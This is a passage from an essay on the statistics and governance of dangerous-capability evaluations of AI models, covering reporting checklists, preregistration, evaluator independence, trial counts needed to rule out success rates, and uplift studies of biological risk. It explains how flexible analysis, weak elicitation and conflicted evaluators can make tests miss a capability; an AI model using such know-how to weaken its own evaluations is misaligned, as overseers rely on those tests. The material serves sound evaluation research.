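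Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that the papers in their audit with negative conclusions would have tested models further behind the frontier, but they found no significant difference. They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at some diagnosis may be reading something true, but often can't tell from the paper which systems it is true of.

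They propose a 13-item checklist for authors and would have journals reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, whether the paper claims to describe the best available AI or only a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences. This would be an easy improvement, but the checklist mostly covers the model and its settings. Ruling out a capability also requires specifying the task population, the success rate to be excluded and the period for which the claim should hold, and the checklist has no separate items for these.

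### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Even a complete measured statement leaves the argument from task to threat unexamined. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the developer has identified every serious threat, that a model must be able to do the test tasks to carry out those threats, and that the testers have drawn out the model's abilities adequately. If a developer cannot justify its assumptions well enough, Barnett and Thiergart want the regulator to halt development.

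Developers who use today's results to justify training a stronger model also assume that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, early enough for somebody to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two could appear together if they have a common cause. For instance, a new elicitation method might improve both at once.

Stating assumptions is much easier than justifying them. Goemans and colleagues set out their cyber argument claim by claim, list ways it could fail, and still leave some of it as "an assumption unsupported by evidence". One such assumption is that they have identified every important reason why a test might underestimate the model. A regulator who strictly enforced Barnett and Thiergart's rule would probably have to reject even this unusually careful argument. Barnett and Thiergart might well accept that consequence, given how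 little they think evaluations can show. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) takes a more moderate approach, in which assessors demand more evidence when errors would be severe or hard to reverse. It also warns assessors that filling in a documentation checklist does not establish that the evidence supports the claim.

Current reports mostly fail at the easier part, which is stating the test settings. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same kind of result, the outside parties reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none. Most of the results are ordinary benchmark scores rather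 than safety tests, so the figures do not show how well developers justify their rule-outs. But a reader who does not know the settings cannot judge whether the elicitation was adequate.

Some details are missing for good reason, since a full account of a biological weapons test might help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests sorting information into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves. That risk could justify withholding the test questions from the public, but it seems unlikely to justify withholding the token budget, or withholding the assumptions from a regulator.

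## Why fix the protocol before seeing the results?

A test result can be reported completely and accurately and still mislead if the evaluators chose the details of the test after seeing the scores. For example, a report might state that a model completed fewer than half of 25 database tasks under a strict scoring rule. If the evaluators decided to count only database tasks and score them strictly because the model did badly that way, the result is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

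### How later choices weaken a result

Suppose a test has 100 programming tasks, with 25 each on databases, websites, networks and data analysis, and the threshold is completing half of them. If the evaluators count all 100 tasks, a model with a 70% chance of success on each one would fall below the threshold only about once in 100,000 tests.

But suppose nobody wrote a protocol, and the evaluators make three decisions after they see the results:

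- They can count all the tasks, or only the kind they consider closest to the real threat.
- They can accept every solution that passes the automatic checks, or have a reviewer read the code as well. The reviewer rejects a tenth of the passing solutions, at random, which lowers the model's chance of success to 63%.
- They can keep the cut-off at 50%, or raise it to 60% because the tasks turned out easier than they expected.

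An evaluator could defend any of these choices. Together they allow 20 analyses, and the model's true success rate is above the cut-off in all of them. The table shows how often at least one analysis would still put the model below the cut-off.

| What the evaluators can choose afterwards | Chance that some analysis puts the model below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001% |
| Which tasks to count | 7% |
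| Which tasks to count, and the scoring rule | 32% |
| Which tasks to count, the scoring rule and the cut-off | 76% |

The bottom figure comes from the binomial distribution. With the reviewer, the model has a 63% chance of completing each task, so it has about a 30% chance of completing 14 or fewer of the 25 tasks of one kind, which misses the 60% cut-off. The chance that it reaches the cut-off on all four kinds is therefore about 0.7⁴, or 24%. In the other 76% of tests, the evaluators could truthfully report a score below the cut-off on at least one kind of task.

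This is a worst case, since it assumes that the evaluators always find and report the least impressive analysis. If they do, the detection probability falls from almost 100% to 24%. A reader who initially saw a 30% chance that the model was above the threshold should then lower that only to about 25% after a negative report, even if models below the threshold always get negative reports. If the evaluators would have counted all 100 tasks whatever the results, the reader should lower it almost to zero.

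This can happen even when evaluators are honest and try only one of the 20 analyses. They may see that the model struggled with databases, remember that a real attacker would need databases, and report that part of the test. Had the model struggled with networks, they would have found an equally good reason to report networks. Either way, the results determined which analysis they ran. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths in 2013, and argued that it can arise without deliberate fishing, even when researchers chose their hypothesis beforehand. Asking evaluators whether they went looking for a low score is therefore of little use, because they can honestly answer no.

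Tests of AI systems involve unusually many of these choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just seen. Vaccaro varied the model, its instructions, the question, the anchor's size and presentation, and the treatment of outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the human pattern and presented their agreement as evidence that the finding was robust.

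Vaccaro's demonstration is a good warning against generalising from one version, but it makes the analysis seem to matter somewhat more than it does. Of the things Vaccaro varied, only the treatment of outliers was a choice about how to analyse the same data. Results may also differ between models because one really is prone to anchoring and another is not. Still, a researcher who runs several versions and reports only one misleads readers, even if the differences between versions are real.

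### When the temptation is to find nothing

Scientists adopted preregistration mainly to counter the opposite temptation. Psychologists usually hope to find an effect, because journals prefer positive results, and flexible analysis makes an effect easier to find. Vaccaro notes that when a large project repeated published psychology studies, only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

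Brian Nosek and colleagues argued in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018) that preregistration lets readers distinguish a prediction that passed a test from an explanation devised afterwards to fit the results. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration works.

A developer testing for a dangerous ability may prefer a null result, because stronger safeguards are expensive. This preference is in one respect harder to guard against than a psychologist's wish to find an effect, because the psychologist's result must still pass a significance test, which is meant to screen out chance findings. A developer who wants a null result has no similar test to pass, and careless work tends to produce one.

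A preregistered plan in psychology mainly limits what researchers may do with their data. A protocol for a capability evaluation must therefore also commit the evaluators to a minimum amount of work, including how many trials they will run and when they may stop trying to draw out the ability. If preregistration helps with safety tests, evaluators who use it should place more models above thresholds, and a rise in null results would not be a sign that it is working, as it would be in psychology.

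A fixed protocol also constrains anyone who would benefit from a high score. A company advertising a new model wants to do well on general benchmarks, and an outside tester may get more attention for an alarming finding than for a dull one.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point. On one criterion, developers earn half a point for stating what test results or other evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion, and the full point if they also state whether they preregistered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party.

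A developer can meet the half-point requirement after the test, when it is easy to name conditions that the model did not satisfy. Read literally, the criterion would give even the full point to a developer who truthfully reports that it preregistered nothing. This fits STREAM's purpose, which is to grade the reporting and not the tests, but it means a perfect score does not prove that anyone fixed the decision rule in advance.

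McCaslin and colleagues also supply sample wording that is much stricter than the minimum. In it, a hypothetical developer says it will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold, and it shares those conditions with the British and American government testing institutes before running the evaluations. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

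A sceptic could still ask which benchmarks count and how hard the developer will try to score well on them. Other STREAM criteria require developers to report such details, but they can do so accurately without having settled them beforehand. To close these gaps, a protocol would have to name the benchmarks, the elicitation and the scoring as well as the conditions.

Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in the framework behind *Evaluation Cards*, their system for presenting published results in a common format. They built the framework by reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and extracting 730 recommendations. The framework lists preregistration under evaluation design. The items to settle before running an evaluation include the protocol, scoring, pilot runs and baselines.

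The working version of the cards has no fields for commitments made before a test. It draws on published sources, and Reuel and colleagues worried that evaluators would not adopt a system that required unpublished information. They leave those commitments to separate preregistration systems. This is a sensible way to get the cards used, but a completed card may describe a test that had no plan set in advance.

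For the same reason, their survey of public results cannot show how many evaluators fixed a protocol in advance. It does show that there is little documentation of any kind, since the cards for the median benchmark were only 10.7% complete. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually cannot compare different evaluators' choices.

Vaccaro's preregistration template is the most detailed of these proposals. It is for behavioural experiments, such as having AI agents negotiate or respond to moral dilemmas, but most of it would suit capability evaluations too. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on computation and the rule for interpreting the result. They also decide beforehand how to treat refusals and malformed answers, which matters a great deal when the aim is to rule out a capability. If they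 plan to check whether a finding holds across several prompts or models, they must list them all in advance and report them all later.

The template also has researchers disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Vaccaro accepts that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often legitimate. Readers should still know about it, because the researchers may have kept the prompt that produced the pattern they expected.

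In a capability evaluation, trying fifteen prompts and keeping the best is good elicitation. The risk is that evaluators keep a mediocre prompt after a better one came close to the threshold. Evaluators who adapt the template should therefore also disclose the best score from any pilot run and the setup that produced it. Some drop from the best pilot to the official test is normal, because the best score from fifteen small pilots is partly luck. But a developer whose pilot reached 55% and whose official test reached 35% should have to explain the difference.

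### Objections to a fixed plan

Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, doubted in 2023 that preregistering such experiments was worthwhile. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low cost is a reason to preregister, because researchers can search through far more versions of an experiment than they could afford to run on people. Publishing the code would not reveal the versions they discarded, though it would let others repeat the final one. Outsiders usually cannot repeat even the final version of a confidential test of biological weapons knowledge.

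A more awkward problem is that a developer can explore first and register afterwards. By the time of a model's official test, the developer has probably run many informal ones and can roughly predict the score. Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher could sign it anyway. The statement would at least make lying riskier, because it would remain in a dated record that logs or a former employee could contradict. Registering before training gives better protection, because a developer cannot fit its tasks and cut-offs to the scores of a model it has not yet trained.

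A plan registered early may be out of date by the time of the test. Better harnesses appear within months, and a new model may work in ways that nobody planned for. Evaluators who stuck to the old plan would underestimate the model, which is the error they were trying to avoid. Evaluators should instead amend the plan and date the amendment. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change a registered interpretation if it openly acknowledges the change. When evaluators can foresee a problem, they can write the response into the plan. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers commit to using harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

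Some amendments deserve more suspicion than others. Adding a better harness or allowing more attempts makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability, so there is little reason to discourage such changes. If evaluators drop tasks, tighten the scoring or raise the cut-off after seeing results, they should also report the outcome under the original plan. In the 100-task example, the evaluators could still argue that only databases matter, but readers would also learn that the model completed about 70 of the 100 tasks.

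Publishing a plan that contains the tasks could spoil the test, because developers might train on them, either deliberately or because the tasks end up in text collected from the web. Some tasks would also help an attacker. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, forbids companies from training on its evaluations and reports only overall statistics, so that developers cannot single out particular tasks to train for. But readers who see only overall statistics cannot tell whether someone left out an inconvenient set of tasks.

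Sealed registration avoids most of this conflict. The evaluators give the full plan to a third party and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing a single word of the plan would change the hash, so anyone who later sees the plan can check that it is the original. A developer could cheat by sealing several plans and revealing only the convenient one, so the register should list every plan for a given model, and the developer should have to account for all of them.

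Evaluators can leave part of the plan unsealed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that they specify why they developed a test, what risk it concerns and which contexts its results apply to. They can usually disclose this much without revealing any tasks.

Another common worry is that a fixed protocol leaves no room for surprises, since many important findings about AI systems have come from unplanned exploration. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the findings as exploratory, and can then confirm them in a new preregistered study. For dangerous abilities, the label should count less against evidence that a model has the ability than against evidence that it lacks it. If a model fails all the planned trials and a tester then gets it to write a working exploit with an odd prompt,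 the model can write the exploit, and nobody should wait for a confirmatory study before taking precautions. If the model passes the planned test and the developer then finds a reason to discount the passes, the developer should have to run a new test.

Critics also point out that any single plan is arbitrary. Choosing the database tasks in advance is better than choosing them afterwards, but they are still only a quarter of the test. One remedy is for evaluators to list a range of analyses in advance, with a rule for combining them, such as the worst-case summary Vaccaro mentions. In the example, evaluators could agree to report the model as below the threshold only if all 20 analyses put it there. They would then practically never miss the model with a 70% success rate, but they would raise more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 35%, well below the threshold, would still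 reach 50% on at least one kind of task in about 22% of tests. A developer might reasonably accept these extra false alarms when the risk is catastrophic but not when it is minor.

The most serious limitation of preregistration is that a plan fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A developer could preregister ten runs with a poor harness, follow the protocol, and report ten failures. Registration would show that the developer had not moved the cut-off, but the test would still be unlikely to detect the capability. Some scientific journals address this problem with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. Safety tests could work the same way if whoever receives the plan also reviews it and can object in time to improve the test.

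### Who should hold the plan?

Anyone can check a dated copy of a plan against a published hash, so the party keeping the copy needs little independence. But someone also has to review the plan, judge the amendments and speak up if the developer departs from it, and a party that depends on the developer for money or future work may be reluctant to do so.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, has written independence rules for outside evaluators that could also apply to the holder of a plan. Transluce, the non-profit research group that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, published in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The Forum's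 *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers evaluators who work inside a company. They must keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with AI developers, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the Forum, thinks these rules leave most of the problem unsolved. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the money and staff behind the member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support the evaluators, and employees move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman doubts the public would accept a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco companies, and argues that putting a non-profit in the middle does not remove the influence.

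These ties do not show that money has changed any particular result, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that they do. The direction of any bias is also unclear. Many of the charities fund this work because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, which might make their grantees more inclined to find dangerous abilities. But the objection is partly about public trust, and a negative result is of little use to a regulator if it reassures only people who already trust the evaluator.

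Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks itself, but the standard should not depend on evaluators volunteering more than the checklist covers.

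AEF-1 also does not expressly stop one AI company from controlling the evaluator of another, although the evaluator would have to disclose that a competitor owns shares in it. OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Future access is probably the more important gap for the holder of a plan. An evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again has a reason to let a doubtful amendment pass, even if it owns no shares in the company and has never worked for it.

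The Forum could easily fix some of these gaps, for instance by extending the employment question to recent jobs and pending offers, but the problem of future access will remain as long as developers choose who checks them. A plan holder that the developer neither pays nor selects would avoid that problem. The government institutes in STREAM's model wording come closest, though they may also want to stay on good terms with companies that give them access voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. This body could also hold sealed plans.

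Anyone holding a developer's test plan would need the right to announce that the developer had broken it, even if the details were confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial precedent, because Anthropic could redact non-public information but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

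## How many failed trials rule out a given success rate?

Evaluators have to specify in the protocol how many trials they will run, and the right number depends on the success rate they want to rule out. If the agent in the bug-repair example fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1% at the same confidence, the agent would have to fail all of 299 runs. Both figures assume independent runs and a competent test, and running more trials does not correct weak elicitation.

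### The upper bound

An agent that succeeds on a fraction p of its runs fails any one run with probability 1 − p, and fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators who have seen n failures look for the value of p at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. An agent with a higher success rate would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With 50 failures and no successes, the bound falls to 5.8%, and it takes 299 failures to bring it below 1%. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the bound.

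The 95% means that evaluators who always calculate bounds this way will set one below the true success rate in at most 5% of their tests. It does not mean that this agent's success rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That probability also depends on the prior.

If the agent succeeds once or twice, the evaluators find the success rate at which they would see that many successes or fewer only 5% of the time. For one success in n trials, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 for p. The solution is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, upper bound.

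| Trials | Upper bound with no successes | With one success | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

A single success therefore means that evaluators need many more trials. To get an upper bound below 1% on the success rate, they need 473 trials if the agent succeeds once and 628 if it succeeds twice.

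Kaur applied the calculation to eight widely used sets of safety tests, most of which count harmful outputs. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000. Ruling out one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials, three times what Kaur treats as the practical limit. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

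### Giving a safe model a fair chance of passing

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluators assume that the agent's success rate is at or above the threshold. They reject this assumption only if the agent does so badly that an agent at the threshold would rarely do as badly by chance. The test is one-sided because nobody needs to show that the success rate is above some minimum.

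If the threshold is 5%, an agent needs at least 59 failures and no successes to pass. This is a harsh rule for an agent whose true success rate is 1%, because it has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs and so missing clearance. The chance that a test clears an agent that really is below the threshold is the test's power. Evaluators can raise it by running more trials and allowing a few successes:

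| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing an agent with a 5% success rate | Chance of clearing an agent with a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 93% |

With fewer than 59 trials, evaluators cannot rule out a 5% success rate, even if every run fails. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reanalysed existing data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to rule out the success rates implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their result does not show that the models had the abilities.

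### Setting the threshold when users can retry

Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how many times a user can try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who reports 299 failures and a success rate below 1% therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who tries as many times as the evaluators did.

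If the developer wants a user with m tries to have at most a 5% chance of any success, the success rate p must be low enough that (1 − p)ᵐ is at least 0.95. By the formula for the upper bound, evaluators then need about 58 trials, all of them failures, for each try the user gets. A user with ten tries requires about 585 trials, and one with 300 requires about 17,500.

Retrying helps most when attempts take little time or effort and the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can run hundreds of attempts overnight and will know when one works, whereas someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks to find out that it has failed, and can make only a few attempts. A success rate that is tolerable for the laboratory procedure could therefore be alarming for the software attack, so anyone setting a threshold should state what they assume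 about retries.

How the successes are spread over the tasks also matters. An agent with an average success rate of 1% might have a 1% chance on every task, or it might always complete one task in a hundred and never the others. Given 300 attempts at a randomly chosen task, the first agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, while the second still has only a 1% chance. Evaluators who run each task only once cannot tell these agents apart.

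### Repeated runs of the same task

Running tasks repeatedly would distinguish the two agents, and it is usually easier than writing new tasks. But repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If an agent fails a task because it can't use a piece of software, it will probably fail the next run for the same reason. Running 30 tasks ten times each therefore produces 300 results, but less evidence about the agent's general success rate than running 300 different tasks once.

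The usual correction divides the number of results by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. A correlation of 0 means the runs are independent, and a correlation of 1 means all runs of a task end the same way. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 results are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. Increasing the runs to a hundred per task would raise this only to 59, and no number of repeats could raise it above 60. Adding thirty new tasks, run ten times each, would raise it from 55 to 109.

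Kaur warns against putting the 55 into the formula for the upper bound, which would give 5.3% if all the runs fail, because the design effect is only an approximation based on variances and the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends calculating the ordinary bound alongside one from a model that allows for the correlation. One such model, the beta-binomial, lets the success rate vary from task to task. For 30 tasks with ten failures each and a correlation of 0.5, it gives a bound of about 3.4%. The ordinary bound, which assumes independent trials, is 1%, so ignoring the correlation would make the result look more than three times as strong as it is.

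Evaluators who see only failures cannot estimate the correlation from their own results, because those results don't vary. They have to use an estimate from models that sometimes succeed, or assume the worst case, in which every run of a task ends the same way. In that case, the 30 tasks count as 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%.

Published results often leave out the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. From this, a reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce at least one such response in five attempts. But a reader can't work out what share of the responses users receive would be harmful, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640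 responses were.

Repeating a task also cannot show how the agent would do on untested tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. The calculations in this section avoid that question by assuming the evaluators drew the tasks at random from the population named in the measured statement.

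### Stopping early

Trials can be expensive, so evaluators may want to stop as soon as the results look clear. If they do this informally, they will clear too many models. For example, they might check the results after 59, 93, 124 and 153 trials and stop the first time the agent meets the requirement in the power table above. Each check has at most a 5% chance of clearing an agent with a 5% success rate, but the chance that at least one of the four clears it is about 11%.

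A sequential test allows for early stopping by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running comparison of two hypotheses. Here these could be that the agent's success rate is 1%, which would be acceptable, or 5%, which would not. The test works as follows:

1. The evaluators start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each failure, they multiply the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, because failure is slightly more likely at the lower success rate.
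3. After each success, they divide the ratio by 5, because success is five times as likely at the higher rate.
4. They clear the agent if the ratio reaches 18, and stop without clearing it if the ratio falls to about 0.1.

The limits depend on the error rates the evaluators will accept. In this example, they want a 90% chance of clearing an agent with a 1% success rate and a 5% chance of clearing one with a 5% success rate, so the limit for clearing an agent is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. An agent that never succeeds is cleared after 71 trials. Each success raises the number of failures needed by about 39, and two successes in the first 25 trials end the test without clearing the agent.

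Testing an agent with a 1% success rate would take roughly 100 trials on average, compared with 153 in a fixed test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the ability is absent. The main disadvantage is that a single test can run much longer than the average, particularly if the agent's success rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. Evaluators would need to plan for this or specify in the protocol a maximum number of trials and the result to record if they reach it.

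### Testing several abilities at once

A developer rarely tests for only one dangerous ability. Suppose it runs ten tests, one for each ability, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold. If a model is at all ten thresholds and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one test wrongly clears it.

Evaluators need to correct for the number of tests if the developer will act on each clearance separately, for example by relaxing cybersecurity safeguards because the model passed the cybersecurity test. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests and a permitted error rate of 5%, each test can have only a 0.5% chance of a wrong clearance. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 failures per ability, compared with 299 for a single test. Bukkapatnam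 and Karuturi also derive a correction based on the Simes method, which ranks the results by strength and can be less strict when several abilities appear to be absent.

No correction is necessary if the developer makes only one claim, that all ten abilities are absent, and makes it only if the model passes every test. The claim is wrong only if the model has at least one of the abilities and still passes the test for it. The chance of that happening on that test is at most 5%, so the chance of wrongly making the joint claim is also at most 5%.

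However, the joint claim reduces statistical power. If a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. If it fails one, the developer may be tempted to drop the joint claim and report the nine tests it passed. The developer would then be clearing the model on each test separately, and should have used the stricter error rate from the start.

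### When "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

In threat simulations and similar studies, researchers give an AI system to a randomly chosen group of participants to measure uplift, which is how much the AI helps them.

These studies usually start by assuming that the AI makes no difference, then look for evidence against that assumption. In the test described above, the evaluators started from the opposite assumption, that the ability was present. Power here means the chance of finding an uplift that exists, much like detection probability. A small study will often fail to find one, like the clinical trials that Altman and Bland criticised.

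OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which had involved GPT-4.

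On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. OpenAI tested each measure, stage and group separately, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found no significant differences. It reported "at most a mild uplift" but said the result was not conclusive.

"At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result does not establish. OpenAI admitted that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It also disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

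Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He thought a single test of total accuracy would have answered the study's one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could have been significant with more participants, and that the study measured access to information, not the ability to make anything.

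The criticism of the correction seems right to me in substance. The correction protects against false alarms, and in this study a false alarm would have meant wrongly concluding that GPT-4 was dangerous.

OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. When evaluators start by assuming that an ability is present, the same correction is the cautious choice because it makes a model harder to clear.

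Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five stages, more experts reached a score of eight with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts answered all five sets of questions, so unlike coin tosses, the five results are not independent. On one stage, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, and one of the 25 without it did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time. Marcus sensibly called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test.

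### The smallest effect that matters

To show that an AI system makes little difference, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. In an equivalence test, they set a margin on either side of no effect, and conclude that the effect is negligible only if they can reject every effect above the upper margin and every effect below the lower one. For a dangerous ability, only the upper margin matters, because the concern is that the AI might help attackers. The researchers then need an upper bound on the uplift that is below the margin, just as evaluators of an agent need an upper bound on its success rate that is below the threshold.

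*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests whenever an uplift study finds no significant difference. It also recommends recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift of concern, and reporting results with and without corrections for multiple tests. Its example of an uplift of concern is a fivefold increase in performance.

Fivefold may be too generous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a future laboratory trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a considerably smaller uplift could still be worth preventing.

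### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind so far, which tested whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

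The participants attempted five tasks using harmless materials, without instruction from the staff. Three core tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers preregistered completion of all three as the main outcome, and the scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval excludes a fivefold or even a threefold uplift, but not a doubling. Someone who had settled on fivefold as the smallest uplift that matters could therefore count the trial as a negative result for these tasks and models, but someone worried about a doubling could not.

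The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI made no difference and success remained this rare, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubled success rate.

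Other results from the trial suggest that the AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. This was reasonable in a safety study, but it makes a single significant result less convincing.

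After seeing the data, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but that interval is for completing all three core tasks, while this one is a prediction for a single new task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect".

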